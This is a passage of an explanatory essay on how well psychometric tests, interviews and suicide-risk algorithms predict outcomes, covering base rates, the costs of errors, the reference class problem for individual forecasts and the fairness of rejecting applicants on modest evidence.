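Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than going by the base rate alone. They were writing about clinical psychology, where practitioners use test scores to decide who has a disorder or is likely to do something dangerous. When nearly everybody falls into one category, a psychologist can be right most of the time by putting everyone in it. Meehl and Rosen complained that nobody could judge most published tests by this standard, because reports of them "virtually never" gave base rates.

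The firm with ten good applicants in 100 shows how a valid test can fail. If the firm predicts that nobody will be satisfactory and hires no one, it makes ten mistakes, one for each good applicant it turns away. Each good worker it then hires on the test removes a mistake, and each bad one adds a mistake. At r = .30 it hires on average 2.2 good workers and 7.8 bad ones:

10 − 2.2 + 7.8 = 15.6 mistakes

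Even at r = .50, the total is 13.6. In general, a test reduces the number of mistakes only when more than half of the people it selects turn out well.

The same thing happens when nearly all the applicants are good. If 90 of the 100 would be satisfactory, a firm that hires everyone makes ten mistakes. If it instead rejects the ten lowest scorers at r = .30, it turns away about two bad workers and about eight good ones, and again makes 15.6 mistakes. With a base rate of 50 percent, the test does reduce mistakes, from 50 in 100 if the firm hires nobody to about 46 if it hires the top ten scorers.

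Meehl and Rosen's comparison applies to an employer that can leave its posts empty. If the firm has to fill all ten, the alternative to the test is a lottery rather than hiring nobody. At a base rate of 10 percent, a lottery produces 18 mistakes on average (nine bad hires and nine good applicants turned away), compared with 15.6 for the test.

The argument applies in full to a doctor who has to say which patients are in danger, because the doctor has no fixed number of places to fill. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a study that the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny published in 1983. He used a large set of rating scales to assess 4,800 men on their first admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston, and classed 803 as at high risk of suicide. Over the next five years, 30 of the 803 died by suicide, as did 37 of the other 3,997.

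The scales had some validity, since the suicide rate was four times as high in the flagged group as in the rest (3.7 percent against 0.9 percent). But Pokorny's classification was wrong about 810 men: 773 who were flagged and did not die by suicide, and 37 who were not flagged and did. A forecast that none of the men would die by suicide would have been wrong about 67.

### What each mistake costs

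That forecast is right 98.6 percent of the time, but no hospital would rely on it. Its accuracy rate treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they seldom are. A test can increase the number of mistakes and still be worth using if it replaces serious mistakes with minor ones.

Hiring has its own version. Suppose the firm is looking for sales staff, and a good one brings in $100,000 while a bad one costs $10,000 before leaving. The base rate is 10 percent, r is .30, and the firm may hire as few people as it likes. Ten hires by each method give, on average:

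lottery: 1 × $100,000 − 9 × $10,000 = $10,000
test: 2.2 × $100,000 − 7.8 × $10,000 = $142,000

Hiring nobody brings in nothing. The test leads to more mistakes than hiring nobody, 15.6 against 10, but each bad hire costs $10,000, and the firm gets two people worth $100,000 each. On these figures, the better test is also worth a good deal more than you would expect from the modest rise in the success ratio. At r = .50, the ten hires bring in $252,000.

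The rule behind the example is that hiring somebody pays if:

chance of success > loss from a bad hire ÷ (loss from a bad hire + gain from a good one)

For the sales staff, the threshold is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 percent. Meehl and Rosen's count of mistakes is the special case in which the gain and the loss are equal, which makes the threshold 50 percent. If a good hire brings in $10,000 and a bad one costs $100,000, as might happen with dangerous machinery, the threshold is 91 percent. Hiring by lottery then loses $10,000 on ten hires, even with a base rate of 90 percent. With r = .30, the success ratio rises to 97 percent, and the ten hires gain about $67,000. But if only half the applicants were suitable, even r = .50 would give a success ratio of 84 percent, which is below the threshold, and the firm should leave the posts empty.

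The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide how much weight to give each mistake, hiring a bad employee or rejecting a good applicant. Employers see their bad hires every day but almost never learn what became of the good applicants they rejected, so they may well give too much weight to bad hires.

### Screening for suicide

Predicting suicide combines all these difficulties, because the outcome is rare, missing a case is terrible, and the harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens to the person next. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pools 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms flagged 45 percent of the people who went on to die by suicide (the sensitivity) and left unflagged 95 percent of those who did not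 (the specificity). About 0.7 percent of the people in these studies died by suicide within a year.

The formula that turns these into a success ratio is Bayes' theorem, which Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, sets out for psychologists:

share of flagged people who have the outcome = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (share of everyone who is flagged)

For 100,000 patients it gives:

| | Died by suicide | Did not | All |
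|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 315 | 4,965 | 5,280 |
| Not flagged | 385 | 94,335 | 94,720 |
| All | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

Six percent of the flagged patients died by suicide, and more than half of the deaths were among people the algorithm had not flagged. The algorithm was wrong 5,350 times, while a forecast of no suicides would have been wrong 700 times. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Most of the studies were of poor or unclear quality, and only three had a low risk of bias.

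The same algorithm looks very different in another population. Spittal and colleagues took one that flags people who will have the outcome ten times as often as people who won't, slightly better than those they reviewed, and worked out what it would achieve in several groups:

| Group and outcome over one year | Base rate | Share of flagged people who have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
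| After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, self-harm | 6.5% | 41% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The last group is the only one in which the algorithm would be right about more than half of the people it flags, which is Meehl and Rosen's condition. Even that figure is too high for a hospital's purposes, since a hospital mostly wants to know about the first days or weeks after discharge, when fewer people will have harmed themselves than over a whole year.

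A researcher can also create a high base rate without meaning to. Many studies compare people known to have harmed themselves with a similar number who have not. In one such study that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, 47 percent of the 600 children had harmed themselves, as had 90 percent of the children flagged. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that 90 percent would fall to about 18 percent at a base rate of 2.1 percent, the average for self-harm in the studies that followed patients over time.

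Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, don't dispute that the share of flagged patients who die by suicide is low, but they object to judging a model by it without considering what happens next to those patients. They think a model should estimate a probability for each patient, and the doctor should choose a threshold according to the treatment on offer. They cite an economic analysis of primary care in the United States which, assuming a specificity of 95 percent, found that a safety plan with follow-up telephone calls would be worth its cost even if only 0.07 percent of the flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide, or 0.8 percent would attempt it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figures were 0.2 and 1.7 percent. A 6 percent share is far above both thresholds for suicide deaths.

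Spittal and colleagues know of this analysis but aren't persuaded, because a test with a high cut-off selects few people for treatment and misses most of those who will die. That is a strong objection to withholding help from unflagged patients when the service has the capacity to help everybody, but a weaker one when it doesn't. Suppose it can telephone 5,280 of the 100,000 patients. If it picks them at random, it will reach about 37 of the 700 who would otherwise die by suicide, and if it uses the algorithm, it will reach 315. If it can telephone all of them, it doesn't need an algorithm, just as Taylor and Russell's employer doesn't need a test when it must hire every applicant.

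Nielssen and colleagues argue that if a treatment is effective and harmless, it's hard to justify denying it to patients in the low-risk group, who are still much more likely to die by suicide than the general public. If it is coercive, such as detention in hospital, it's hard to justify imposing it on the great majority of flagged patients, who would not have died. The second point seems right. If 6 percent of flagged patients would die by suicide, detaining everyone flagged would mean detaining about 16 people who would have lived for every one who would have died. The first point assumes there is enough money and staff to treat everyone.

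Doctors' guidelines are mostly in line with the critics' view. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, those in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise against using the assessments to predict suicide, but clinicians still use them widely. The case for the models is based largely on economic simulations. In one simulation, an English mental health service saved money and slightly improved patients' health by using a model to offer extra care to patients whose estimated risk of suicide was above 1 percent. Choosing that threshold implies that missing a patient who would die is 99 times as bad as giving extra care to one who would not. As of 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial that had tested whether patients do better when their doctors use such a model.

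## What a correlation says about one applicant

A success ratio describes everyone a firm hires, but a manager reading an application is thinking about one person. Suppose the firm with ten posts uses an ability test with r = .31, the revised average, and scores it as before, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One applicant, Anna, scores 60, one standard deviation above average.

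### The range around one forecast

By the forecasting rule, Anna should perform .31 × 1, or .31 standard deviations, above the average applicant. On the bell curve, that forecast puts her at about the 62nd percentile.

That is the middle of a wide spread. As in the calculation of Hull's index, the forecasting errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), here .95. Four fifths of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its middle, so:

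80% range = r × score ± 1.28 × √(1 − r²) = .31 ± 1.22

Anna will therefore probably perform between .91 standard deviations below average and 1.53 above, or between the 18th and the 94th percentile. In ratings, that is from 2.5 to 3.8. Without a test score, the manager's range would have been the 10th to the 90th percentile.

We can use the same spread to calculate the chance that Anna will perform above average. Average performance is .31 below her forecast, and .31 ÷ .95 is about .33 of the standard deviation for people with her score. About 63 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so her chance is about 63 percent. The table lists the chances for other scores.

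| Test score | Forecast percentile | 80% range of percentiles | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27th | 3rd to 73rd | 26% |
| 40 | 38th | 6th to 82nd | 37% |
| 50 | 50th | 11th to 89th | 50% |
| 60 | 62nd | 18th to 94th | 63% |
| 70 | 73rd | 27th to 97th | 74% |

Ben scores 50, and his forecast is .31 lower than Anna's. Either forecast could be wrong, so the difference between their actual performances has a standard deviation of √2 × .95, or 1.34. Anna has a 59% chance of performing better than Ben.

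All of this assumes that r is .31 in this firm. In the revised list, the validity of ability tests ranged from .13 to .49 across most settings, which would put Anna's chance of being above average between 55 and 71 percent. The manager will see only a supervisor's rating, which contains error. At the observed validity of .24, Anna has a 60 percent chance of an above-average rating.

### "Group statistics say nothing about an individual"

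Faced with figures like these, many people conclude that the test tells them nothing about Anna at all. Their argument runs:

1. The r of .31 comes from studies of groups of workers.
2. Anna is one person, and nobody in those groups was exactly like her.
3. A fact about a group says nothing about any one member of it.
4. So the r of .31 says nothing about Anna.

Lines 1 and 2 are true, so the argument depends on line 3. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) point out in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that if line 3 were true, there would have been no reason to run the 1954 Salk polio vaccine trial. The trial compared groups of children, and doctors used the results to make decisions about individual children.

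Some forensic psychologists have put the argument in statistical form. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Dawid examines a card game that Hart, Michie and Cooke used in 2007 to criticise tools that predict violence. The player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The player should win between 74 and 76 percent of 10,000 deals, and between 66 and 82 percent of 100 deals. For a single deal, Hart and colleagues still put the chance of winning at 75 percent, but with a margin of error from 12 to 99 percent, which makes the 75 percent sound worthless.

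Dawid replies that a player either wins or loses a single deal, so the success rate will be 100 percent or 0, and a range from 12 to 99 includes neither. The chance of winning a deal is 75 percent whether the player plays once or all night. In the same way, the 63 percent doesn't become vaguer because there is only one Anna. The range from 55 to 71 percent exists because nobody knows the exact r in this firm, and better data on the firm's own workers would narrow it.

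### One person, several groups

A more careful critic would say only that group statistics give no *definite* answer about an individual, because every individual belongs to many groups. Suppose Anna also scored 40, one standard deviation below average, on a structured interview with r = .42. Of the people with her test score, 63 percent perform above average, compared with 32 percent of those with her interview score. Both figures are correct, but they support opposite predictions about her.

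Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have usually treated it as a problem for defining probability as a frequency, since a frequency always belongs to some group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the main rival accounts, including those that define probability as a tendency in the thing itself or as a reasonable degree of belief. He thinks some versions escape it, but only by leaving unclear why probability should guide decisions. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Anna then has one chance of doing well given the test score, another given the interview and another given both, but no single chance apart from these. He concedes that this leaves open which of these chances someone should act on.

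*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also treats deciding which facts are relevant as the hard part of assigning a probability to one person. A doctor who explains that a "10 percent chance" is only a degree of belief hasn't helped the patient much, because the doctor still has to know which facts should shape that belief.

For Anna, the firm can at least use both facts. Ability tests and structured interviews correlate about .30, so they partly measure the same thing, and the best weights allow for the overlap:

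weight of test = (.31 − .42 × .30) ÷ (1 − .30²) = .20
weight of interview = (.42 − .31 × .30) ÷ (1 − .30²) = .36

Her forecast is .20 × 1 − .36 × 1, or .16 standard deviations below average, which gives her a 43 percent chance of being above average. A third fact about her would change both figures again.

Dawid doubts that the figure would settle on Anna's true chance if the firm kept adding facts about her. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, a statistician can look at men of Sam's age who smoke, drink and exercise as he does. With each added detail the group gets smaller, until only Sam is left. Employers would run out of people quickly, since ten yes-or-no facts divide applicants into 1,024 groups and the typical validity study covers 40 to 70 workers.

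There may also be two equally sensible groups to choose from. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. A good forecast would use both, but working out how to combine them takes advanced mathematics.

Dawid then starts with individual forecasts. Suppose a forecaster uses any method to give each applicant a probability of turning out above average, and we check the forecasts against what happens. Among all applicants given a 63 percent chance, about 63 in 100 should turn out above average. The same should hold within any subgroup the forecaster could have picked out from the available information, such as applicants over forty. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass every such check, their forecasts for each person must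 become almost identical in the long run.

On this account, a good forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has only test scores should forecast 63 percent for everybody who scores 60. Someone who also has interview scores should forecast 43 percent for people like Anna and 74 percent for those who scored 60 on both. The second forecaster's forecasts still average 63 percent over everyone with a test score of 60, so the two forecasters don't contradict each other.

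Dawid himself points out limits to the account. No forecasting method is guaranteed to pass all the checks. The checks also concern the long run, so a forecaster could change the figure for any one person and still pass, which means the checks never establish Anna's own figure. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. He still thinks people can have some confidence in a forecast about one person if the forecaster's earlier forecasts have held up.

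The reference class problem therefore means that 63 percent isn't a fact about Anna in the way that her height is. Her test score is still informative. A firm that knows only that score has reason to expect slightly better work from her than from Ben, and a firm that knows both of her scores has reason to expect slightly worse work from her than from the average applicant.

### The firm still has to choose

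Paul Meehl, who wrote with Rosen about base rates, had already defended the use of group figures for single cases in a 1954 book. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later appraisal of his work, judges that nobody has significantly improved on that defence. In essence, it is that people who refuse to use the figures still have to choose, and that the rule with the fewest errors over many cases is the best guide to the next one. Suppose Anna and Ben are the only candidates for one post, and the firm knows nothing about them except their test scores:

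1. The firm must hire one of them.
2. In pairs with these scores, the higher scorer is the better performer 59 times in 100.
3. The firm knows nothing that marks this pair as one of the other 41.
4. So the firm should hire Anna.

A family business that will make this choice only once still has reason to hire Anna. Hiring her gives it a 59 percent chance of getting the better worker, compared with 50 percent if it tosses a coin and 41 percent if it hires Ben.

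The business can't expect to see the benefit. If a standard deviation of yearly output is worth $16,000, as assumed earlier, Anna's expected advantage over Ben is about $5,000 a year, but the actual difference between them has a standard deviation of about $21,500. If Anna does badly, the owner may well decide that the test was misleading, though one bad result is hardly any evidence of that.

A firm that hires often will see the benefit of choosing the higher scorer, because the errors largely cancel out across hires. If it chooses the higher scorer in each of 31 pairs like Anna and Ben, there is a 90 percent chance that the people it hires will outperform, on average, the people it turns away. But if the test has no validity in the firm's line of work, choosing the higher scorer won't help, however many people it hires.

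A large employer also has a partial answer to the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem is easier when many predictions are made at once, because statistical tools can efficiently reduce it across all of them, even though they can't solve it for one person. An employer with thousands of past hires could check, for example, whether its forecasts are too low for people who have changed careers, and correct them. The family business has to rely on other people's records for this.

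Line 3 fails when the firm knows something about one of the two applicants that the studies behind r did not take into account. Suppose Ben has already done this job for the firm for seven months as a temporary worker, and his supervisor rated him 4.0, two standard deviations above average. Even if such a trial had a validity of only .22, half the old estimate for job trials, Ben's forecast would be .22 × 2, or .44 standard deviations above average, against .31 for Anna, so the firm should hire Ben.

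Suppose a fire alarm rang through a third of Ben's test. The validity studies covered people who took the test in normal conditions, so his score of 50 doesn't have its usual meaning, and the firm should test him again.

Other unusual facts ought to make no difference. If Ben has rowed across the Atlantic, nobody knows how ocean rowers perform in this job. Meehl's example of a fact that should overrule a formula was a broken leg, when the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday and he has just broken his leg. Anyone can see the injury, and everyone knows how it will affect his plans. Few facts about job applicants are as certain or as relevant, and judges who make exceptions to a rule have a mostly poor record.

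Dawes and colleagues describe a trial of this kind of exception at the University of Oregon. The psychology department's admissions committee did not read applications that fell below a cut-off based on grades and test scores. Dawes secretly forwarded the application of anyone below the cut-off who seemed to have a particular strength that their grades and scores didn't reflect. The other members didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was another applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

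The strengths were therefore less rare than they looked when Dawes came across them one file at a time. We can't tell from this whether the applicants would have done badly, because the department never admitted them.

### Whom to choose and how sure to be

If a manager has no other information, the right choice between Anna and Ben is the same at every r above zero, and only the manager's confidence in that choice should change. Doubt about the chosen candidate is therefore not a reason to choose the other one, though managers often treat it as one.

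| r | Choose | Chance that Anna outperforms Ben | Chance that Anna is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | Anna | 51% | 52% |
| .19 | Anna | 55% | 58% |
| .31 | Anna | 59% | 63% |
| .42 | Anna | 63% | 68% |
| .50 | Anna | 66% | 72% |
| .79 | Anna | 82% | 90% |

The last row answers a question that managers might reasonably ask, which is how good a test would have to be before they could be 90 percent sure that somebody with Anna's score is above average. Nine tenths of a bell curve lies above a point 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, so the forecast for Anna must be 1.28 times the spread around it:

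r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 1.28
r = 1.28 ÷ √(1 + 1.28²) = .79

No method in the revised list reaches much more than half that level. With the ability test (r = .31), an applicant would need a score of about 89 for the same confidence, and fewer than one in 20,000 would score that high.

The confidence figure does matter once the firm has chosen. At 63 percent, it would be unwise to put Anna in sole charge of something on her first day or to skip her early reviews, and it would be sensible to stay in touch with Ben.

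If Anna scores 60 and another applicant scores 59, Anna is the better performer only 51 times in 100, but her expected advantage is still worth about $500 a year. A firm with no other considerations should hire her, though one with a decent reason to prefer the other applicant, such as an earlier start date, gives up very little by choosing that applicant instead.

### What the rejected applicant may fairly be told

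The firm with 100 applicants and 10 posts hires everyone who scores above about 63. So it rejects Anna, even though she has a 63 percent chance of being an above-average performer. If the firm writes to her that she "did not meet the standard required", it is making a claim that it doesn't know to be true and that is probably false.

The firm also does not know that everyone it hired is better than everyone it rejected. At r = .31, a randomly chosen rejected applicant would outperform a randomly chosen new employee about one time in three. The firm can truthfully tell Anna that it had ten posts, that more than ten people scored higher than she did, and that the test predicts performance only modestly.

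Some people would say that the trouble goes deeper than the wording of the letter, and that rejecting somebody on such weak evidence wrongs them:

1. The firm denies Anna a job because it predicts that others will do better.
2. The prediction comes from how other people with her score performed.
3. Nobody should lose something important because of how other people performed, unless the evidence about that person is strong.
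4. A test with r = .31 is not strong evidence about one person.
5. So the firm wrongs Anna.

Line 2 is only half right. The test answers were Anna's own, and the firm used other people's results to interpret them. A manager who trusts a reference or a good interview does the same less formally, since he has learned from other people what these usually mean.

Line 3 is persuasive because it holds where people can be left as they are. A court needs strong evidence to imprison someone, and if the evidence is weak it can let every defendant go. The same reasoning counted against detaining psychiatric patients whom an algorithm had flagged, and it would count against dismissing a worker for a low test score. But the firm will reject 90 of its 100 applicants whatever it does. If it has no strong evidence and may not use weak evidence, it has to draw lots.

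A lottery would have the advantage of implying nothing about the people who lose, but it would turn away more of the applicants who would have done the job well, and they could complain with better reason than Anna. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1986 article in which Meehl made a similar point about psychologists who avoid formulas because they find them dehumanising. He thought it unethical to use a less accurate method on somebody and charge them more for it, and he called the warmer feeling it gives the psychologist "a shabby excuse indeed".

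Meehl's reply works against people who would replace the test with something worse, but Anna still has a good complaint if the firm ignored relevant information that it had or could easily have got. Dawid raises this possibility in discussing parole, where he suggests that the law could fix a short list of facts for assessors to use. A prisoner could then appeal by showing that the list left out something relevant to his case. An applicant can't make such an appeal without knowing what information the employer used, which is a reason for employers to disclose it.

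She also has a complaint if every employer in her field uses the same test. The test's errors largely cancel out for an employer with many hires, but not for her. If the test underrates her, it does so at every firm, and nobody ever finds out. If the firms used different methods of similar quality, some would probably see what the others missed. No single firm is to blame for this or able to correct it.

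It makes more sense, though, to judge the fairness of the decision by whether the firm used the relevant information it had, used it in the same way for everyone, and was honest about how little it could tell. Fairness should not depend on Anna's exact chance of success. That chance is 63 percent, 32 percent or 43 percent, depending on which of her scores the firm looks at, and it would be odd if she were wronged at one of these figures and not at another. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues against a parallel idea in ethics, that whether people may expose others to danger depends on the size of the risk they individually impose. Burri is concerned with serious harm, not hiring, but a similar difficulty arises here.

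The Oregon department went further than most employers do. In the 1970s it published its admissions formula, told people below the cut-off not to waste their time applying, and showed everyone else the probability of admission at each score. According to Dawes and colleagues, some people called this dehumanising, while the professors thought it the most honest thing they could do. The university also lost money because fewer people paid the $25 application fee. The department could state the chances of admission accurately because it made the decision, but any estimate of an applicant's chances of success as a student would have been much less certain.

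An employer that tells applicants their chance of success should say which group the number refers to. Dawid recounts a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain" means. Some in Amsterdam thought it referred to the amount of rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black. "Of every 100 applicants with your score, about 37 would perform above average" is harder to misread than "you have a 37 percent chance".

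### What a low score tells the person who got it

Suppose Maria scores 40 on the same test. Her score is much better evidence about some things than about others, though she may take it as a judgement on whether she is any good.

The applicant's score is quite informative about the ability the test measures. If the test has a reliability of .80, the best forecast for a second attempt is 42, and she has about a 9 in 100 chance of reaching the average of 50. Her real level of this ability has about a 2 in 100 chance of being above average.

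Her test score is much less informative about her job performance. She has a 37 in 100 chance of being an above-average performer, and her 80 percent range runs from the 6th percentile to the 82nd. The two chances differ so much because job performance depends on many things the test doesn't measure.

An applicant's test score is most useful for predicting whether she will be hired. If she scores below 63, she has almost no chance at a firm that takes only people who score above it, even if she would be excellent at the job. When she plans what to do next, this may matter more to her than the forecast of her performance. She would do better to look for employers who choose in some other way than to keep retaking the test.

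Maria also knows far more about herself than the firm does. In Dawid's example, the failure rate among all students is a reasonable estimate of Karl's chance of failing an exam if we know nothing that sets him apart from the others, but not once we learn that he is particularly bright. If Maria has done similar work well for four years, that tells her much more than the test does, and the score should hardly change her mind. The useful evidence is what she has done, preferably as judged by someone else, because a general feeling of being good with people is no more reliable about oneself than about anyone else. If she has never done anything like the job, the score is some of the little evidence she has, and she should expect to be somewhat below average, though she can't be at all sure of it.

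A second low score tells us more if it comes from a different kind of test, because two ability tests largely measure the same thing. If Maria also scored 40 on the structured interview, her chance of being above average would fall from 37 to 26 percent.

People easily read too much into figures like these when the figures are about them. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid thinks the number came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, the top of a range for a large group became an estimate for one woman.

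Dawes and colleagues suggest that forecasts this loose are hard to accept for people who believe that the world gives everyone what they deserve. The best formulas for predicting how people's lives turn out mostly have correlations of .3 or .4, which leaves a great deal to luck. An applicant who thinks this way may prefer to believe that her low score revealed something about her, rather than that she was rejected on a score that revealed little.

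## How well a short informal judgement predicts on its own

An employer who learns how little a test score reveals about Anna may decide to talk to her instead. Most employers interview applicants anyway. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) cites a survey from the 1960s in which 99 percent of 852 organisations used interviews to choose staff. The common kind is the unstructured interview, a free conversation that the interviewer sums up in an overall impression. Its average validity in the revised list is .19. Ability tests average .31, or .22 if we count only studies from this century.

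### What makes a judgement short and informal

A judgement may be called short and informal because it took ten minutes, because the judge asked whatever came to mind, because the judge gave one overall mark, or because the judge had never met the person before. These features don't always go together. A manager can ask five fixed questions in ten minutes and score every answer with a key. Two partners in a law firm can spend a whole day in free conversation with a candidate. A former boss may take two seconds to say "hire her" on the phone after watching her work for three years.

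Making an interview longer probably adds little by itself. In a review of interview research, Judge, Higgins and Cable report that interviewers make their final decision after an average of four minutes of a thirty-minute interview. They then look for evidence that they were right, and those who like an applicant start selling the job. Changing their minds takes more than twice as much favourable information as unfavourable. The four-minute figure is old and interviewers surely vary, but if it is roughly right, interviewers spend most of the other 26 minutes confirming an opinion they already hold.

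Letting interviewers ask anything and give a single overall mark seems to reduce validity more than keeping the interview short does. In the studies that McDaniel and colleagues class as unstructured, interviewers seldom asked everyone the same questions or used a scoring guide. Standardising the questions raises validity fairly consistently. There is some evidence that marking a few separate qualities works better than giving one overall mark or marking every answer.

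Researchers rarely record what the judge already knew. For 25 of their 39 results on unstructured interviews, McDaniel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the interviewers had seen the applicants' test scores. The average observed validity was .14 in those 25 and .32 in the nine where interviewers definitely had not seen any scores. McDaniel and colleagues regard such comparisons as tentative, but the difference leaves some doubt about how well interviewers predict from the conversation alone.

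### Where the .19 comes from

Sackett and colleagues combined two meta-analyses. From McDaniel and colleagues they took nine studies with 531 people, in which supervisors had rated the workers specially for the research. The average observed validity was .21, and correcting for error in the ratings raised it to .27. The second meta-analysis, by Huffcutt and colleagues (2014), sorted interviews into four levels of structure. The two lowest levels, with 23 studies and 2,594 people, had an average observed validity of .13. Correcting for error in the ratings gave .17, and correcting the quarter or so of the studies that had tested applicants for range restriction gave .18. Weighted by the number of people, the two estimates give:

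(531 × .27 + 2,594 × .18) ÷ 3,125 = .195

Sackett and colleagues report the combined estimate as .19. It depends mostly on Huffcutt's studies, because the nine from 1994 were small. If Sackett and colleagues had used all 39 of the 1994 results, which cover 9,330 people and have a corrected average of .23, the estimate would have been .22, still well below the structured interview's .42.

But .19 is probably too high for the sort of conversation most people have in mind. The studies included only interviewers who rated each applicant, which many managers never do. McDaniel and colleagues also left out a military data set because most of its interviews lasted only a few minutes, and another in which examiners screened three people a minute. They expect the "short, casual, conversational interviews" common in business to predict less well than those they reviewed.

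Another argument is that the estimate is too low, because most studies pool the marks of many interviewers, some of whom are more generous than others. If interviewers' average marks vary half as much as the marks each one gives to different applicants, a pooled validity of .19 would mean about .21 for one interviewer ranking his or her own applicants. The difference is small and matters only to an employer who uses one interviewer throughout.

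Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, challenge the gap in validity between structured and unstructured interviews. They report a reanalysis of the 1994 data that put unstructured interviews at .41 and structured ones at .44. The reanalysis used a formula for indirect range restriction, which assumes that earlier hiring narrowed the spread of the workers' real qualities but did not change the random error in their interview marks. Marks from unstructured interviews contain more random error, so the same narrowing in the marks implies more narrowing in the qualities, and the correction is larger. Oh and colleagues also cite evidence that publication bias had inflated the results for structured interviews but not for unstructured ones.

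Both estimates are corrected using a figure for how much hiring had narrowed the spread of interview marks, which comes from only 14 of the 245 results. Sackett and colleagues reject this figure for the reasons they gave for ability tests. Without the correction, the two meta-analyses still disagree about the size of the gap. In the 1994 data, the average observed validity was .18 for unstructured interviews and .24 for structured ones. In the 2014 data, it was .13 and .36. The validity of unstructured interviews was about three quarters that of structured ones in the older data, and about a third in the newer.

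### Fifty students whom a medical school had rejected

In 1979 the Texas legislature told the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 more students after it had already chosen its class of 150. Other schools had by then taken many of the best applicants, so the school admitted applicants it had interviewed and rejected, largely because of their interviews. DeVaul and colleagues (1987), in *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students*, followed both groups and found no meaningful difference in dropout rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

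This evidence is stronger than it may seem because the comparison included people with low interview marks, which avoids range restriction. A valid interview should therefore have produced a clear difference.

How clearly the two groups differ in later performance depends on the gap in their interview marks, the correlation r and the size of the groups. Suppose their interview marks were two standard deviations apart. By the forecasting rule, their later performance should differ by 2 × r standard deviations. With groups of 150 and 50, chance alone can shift that difference by about .32 standard deviations in either direction.

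| If the interview's r was | Expected difference in performance | Chance that the comparison would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| .40 | .80 | Almost none |
| .19 | .38 | About 1 in 3 |
| .10 | .20 | About 3 in 4 |

The episode is strong evidence that the school's interviewers were not good judges of future doctors. But we can't tell from it whether their interviews had no validity or a validity of .10, and it fits reasonably well with the average of .19.

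The result also comes from one school in one year, and it covers only applicants the school had thought worth interviewing. Some of the outcomes were crude too. According to *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (2018), a review of medical school admissions, nearly everyone who enters medical school in many countries graduates, so dropout numbers are a poor guide to who became a better doctor. The review's average for traditional interviews, from more than a hundred results in medical education and employment, is .29 after corrections. That figure includes outcomes such as exam results, which researchers can measure more accurately than a supervisor's opinion.

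### Half a minute of silent film

The best-known evidence for quick impressions comes from the psychologists Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal. In 1992 they pooled 38 results from studies in which people watched or listened to less than five minutes of someone's behaviour, often a stranger's, and researchers compared their judgements with a later or independent outcome. The average correlation was .39, about the same as for a structured interview. Judges who saw less than half a minute did no worse than those who saw four or five minutes.

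In a study of teachers, nine students watched silent clips of 13 university teachers, about 30 seconds for each, and rated them on qualities such as warmth and confidence. The average ratings correlated .76 with end-of-term evaluations from the teachers' own students. In a similar study of schoolteachers, the correlation with the principal's ratings was .68.

The correlation of .76 came from only 13 teachers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .36 to .92. But Tom, Tong and Hesse (2010), in *Thick Slice and Thin Slice Teaching Evaluations*, again found that ratings of 30-second clips correlated with end-of-term evaluations.

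The clips predict end-of-term evaluations, which are also impressions. The students who give them have been reacting for months to the same manner that the judges saw on film, so a teacher who looks warm and confident will score well on both. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled studies that compared student evaluations with how much students had learned, and concluded that the two are unrelated. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2013), students watched a short video of either a fluent or a halting lecturer. Those who saw the fluent one expected to remember more, but they didn't.

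Quick impressions may be quite good at predicting how other people will react to someone, and much worse at predicting what that person will get done. An interviewer who likes an applicant after four minutes may be right that the supervisor will too. Supervisors' ratings probably reflect both how they react to the person and what the person gets done.

The .76 also comes from the combined ratings of nine judges. If any two judges' ratings correlated .30, one judge alone would have reached only about .47. A manager who has read about this research and trusts a first impression is relying on a result that depends largely on combining several people's ratings.

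### Why several conversations are better than one

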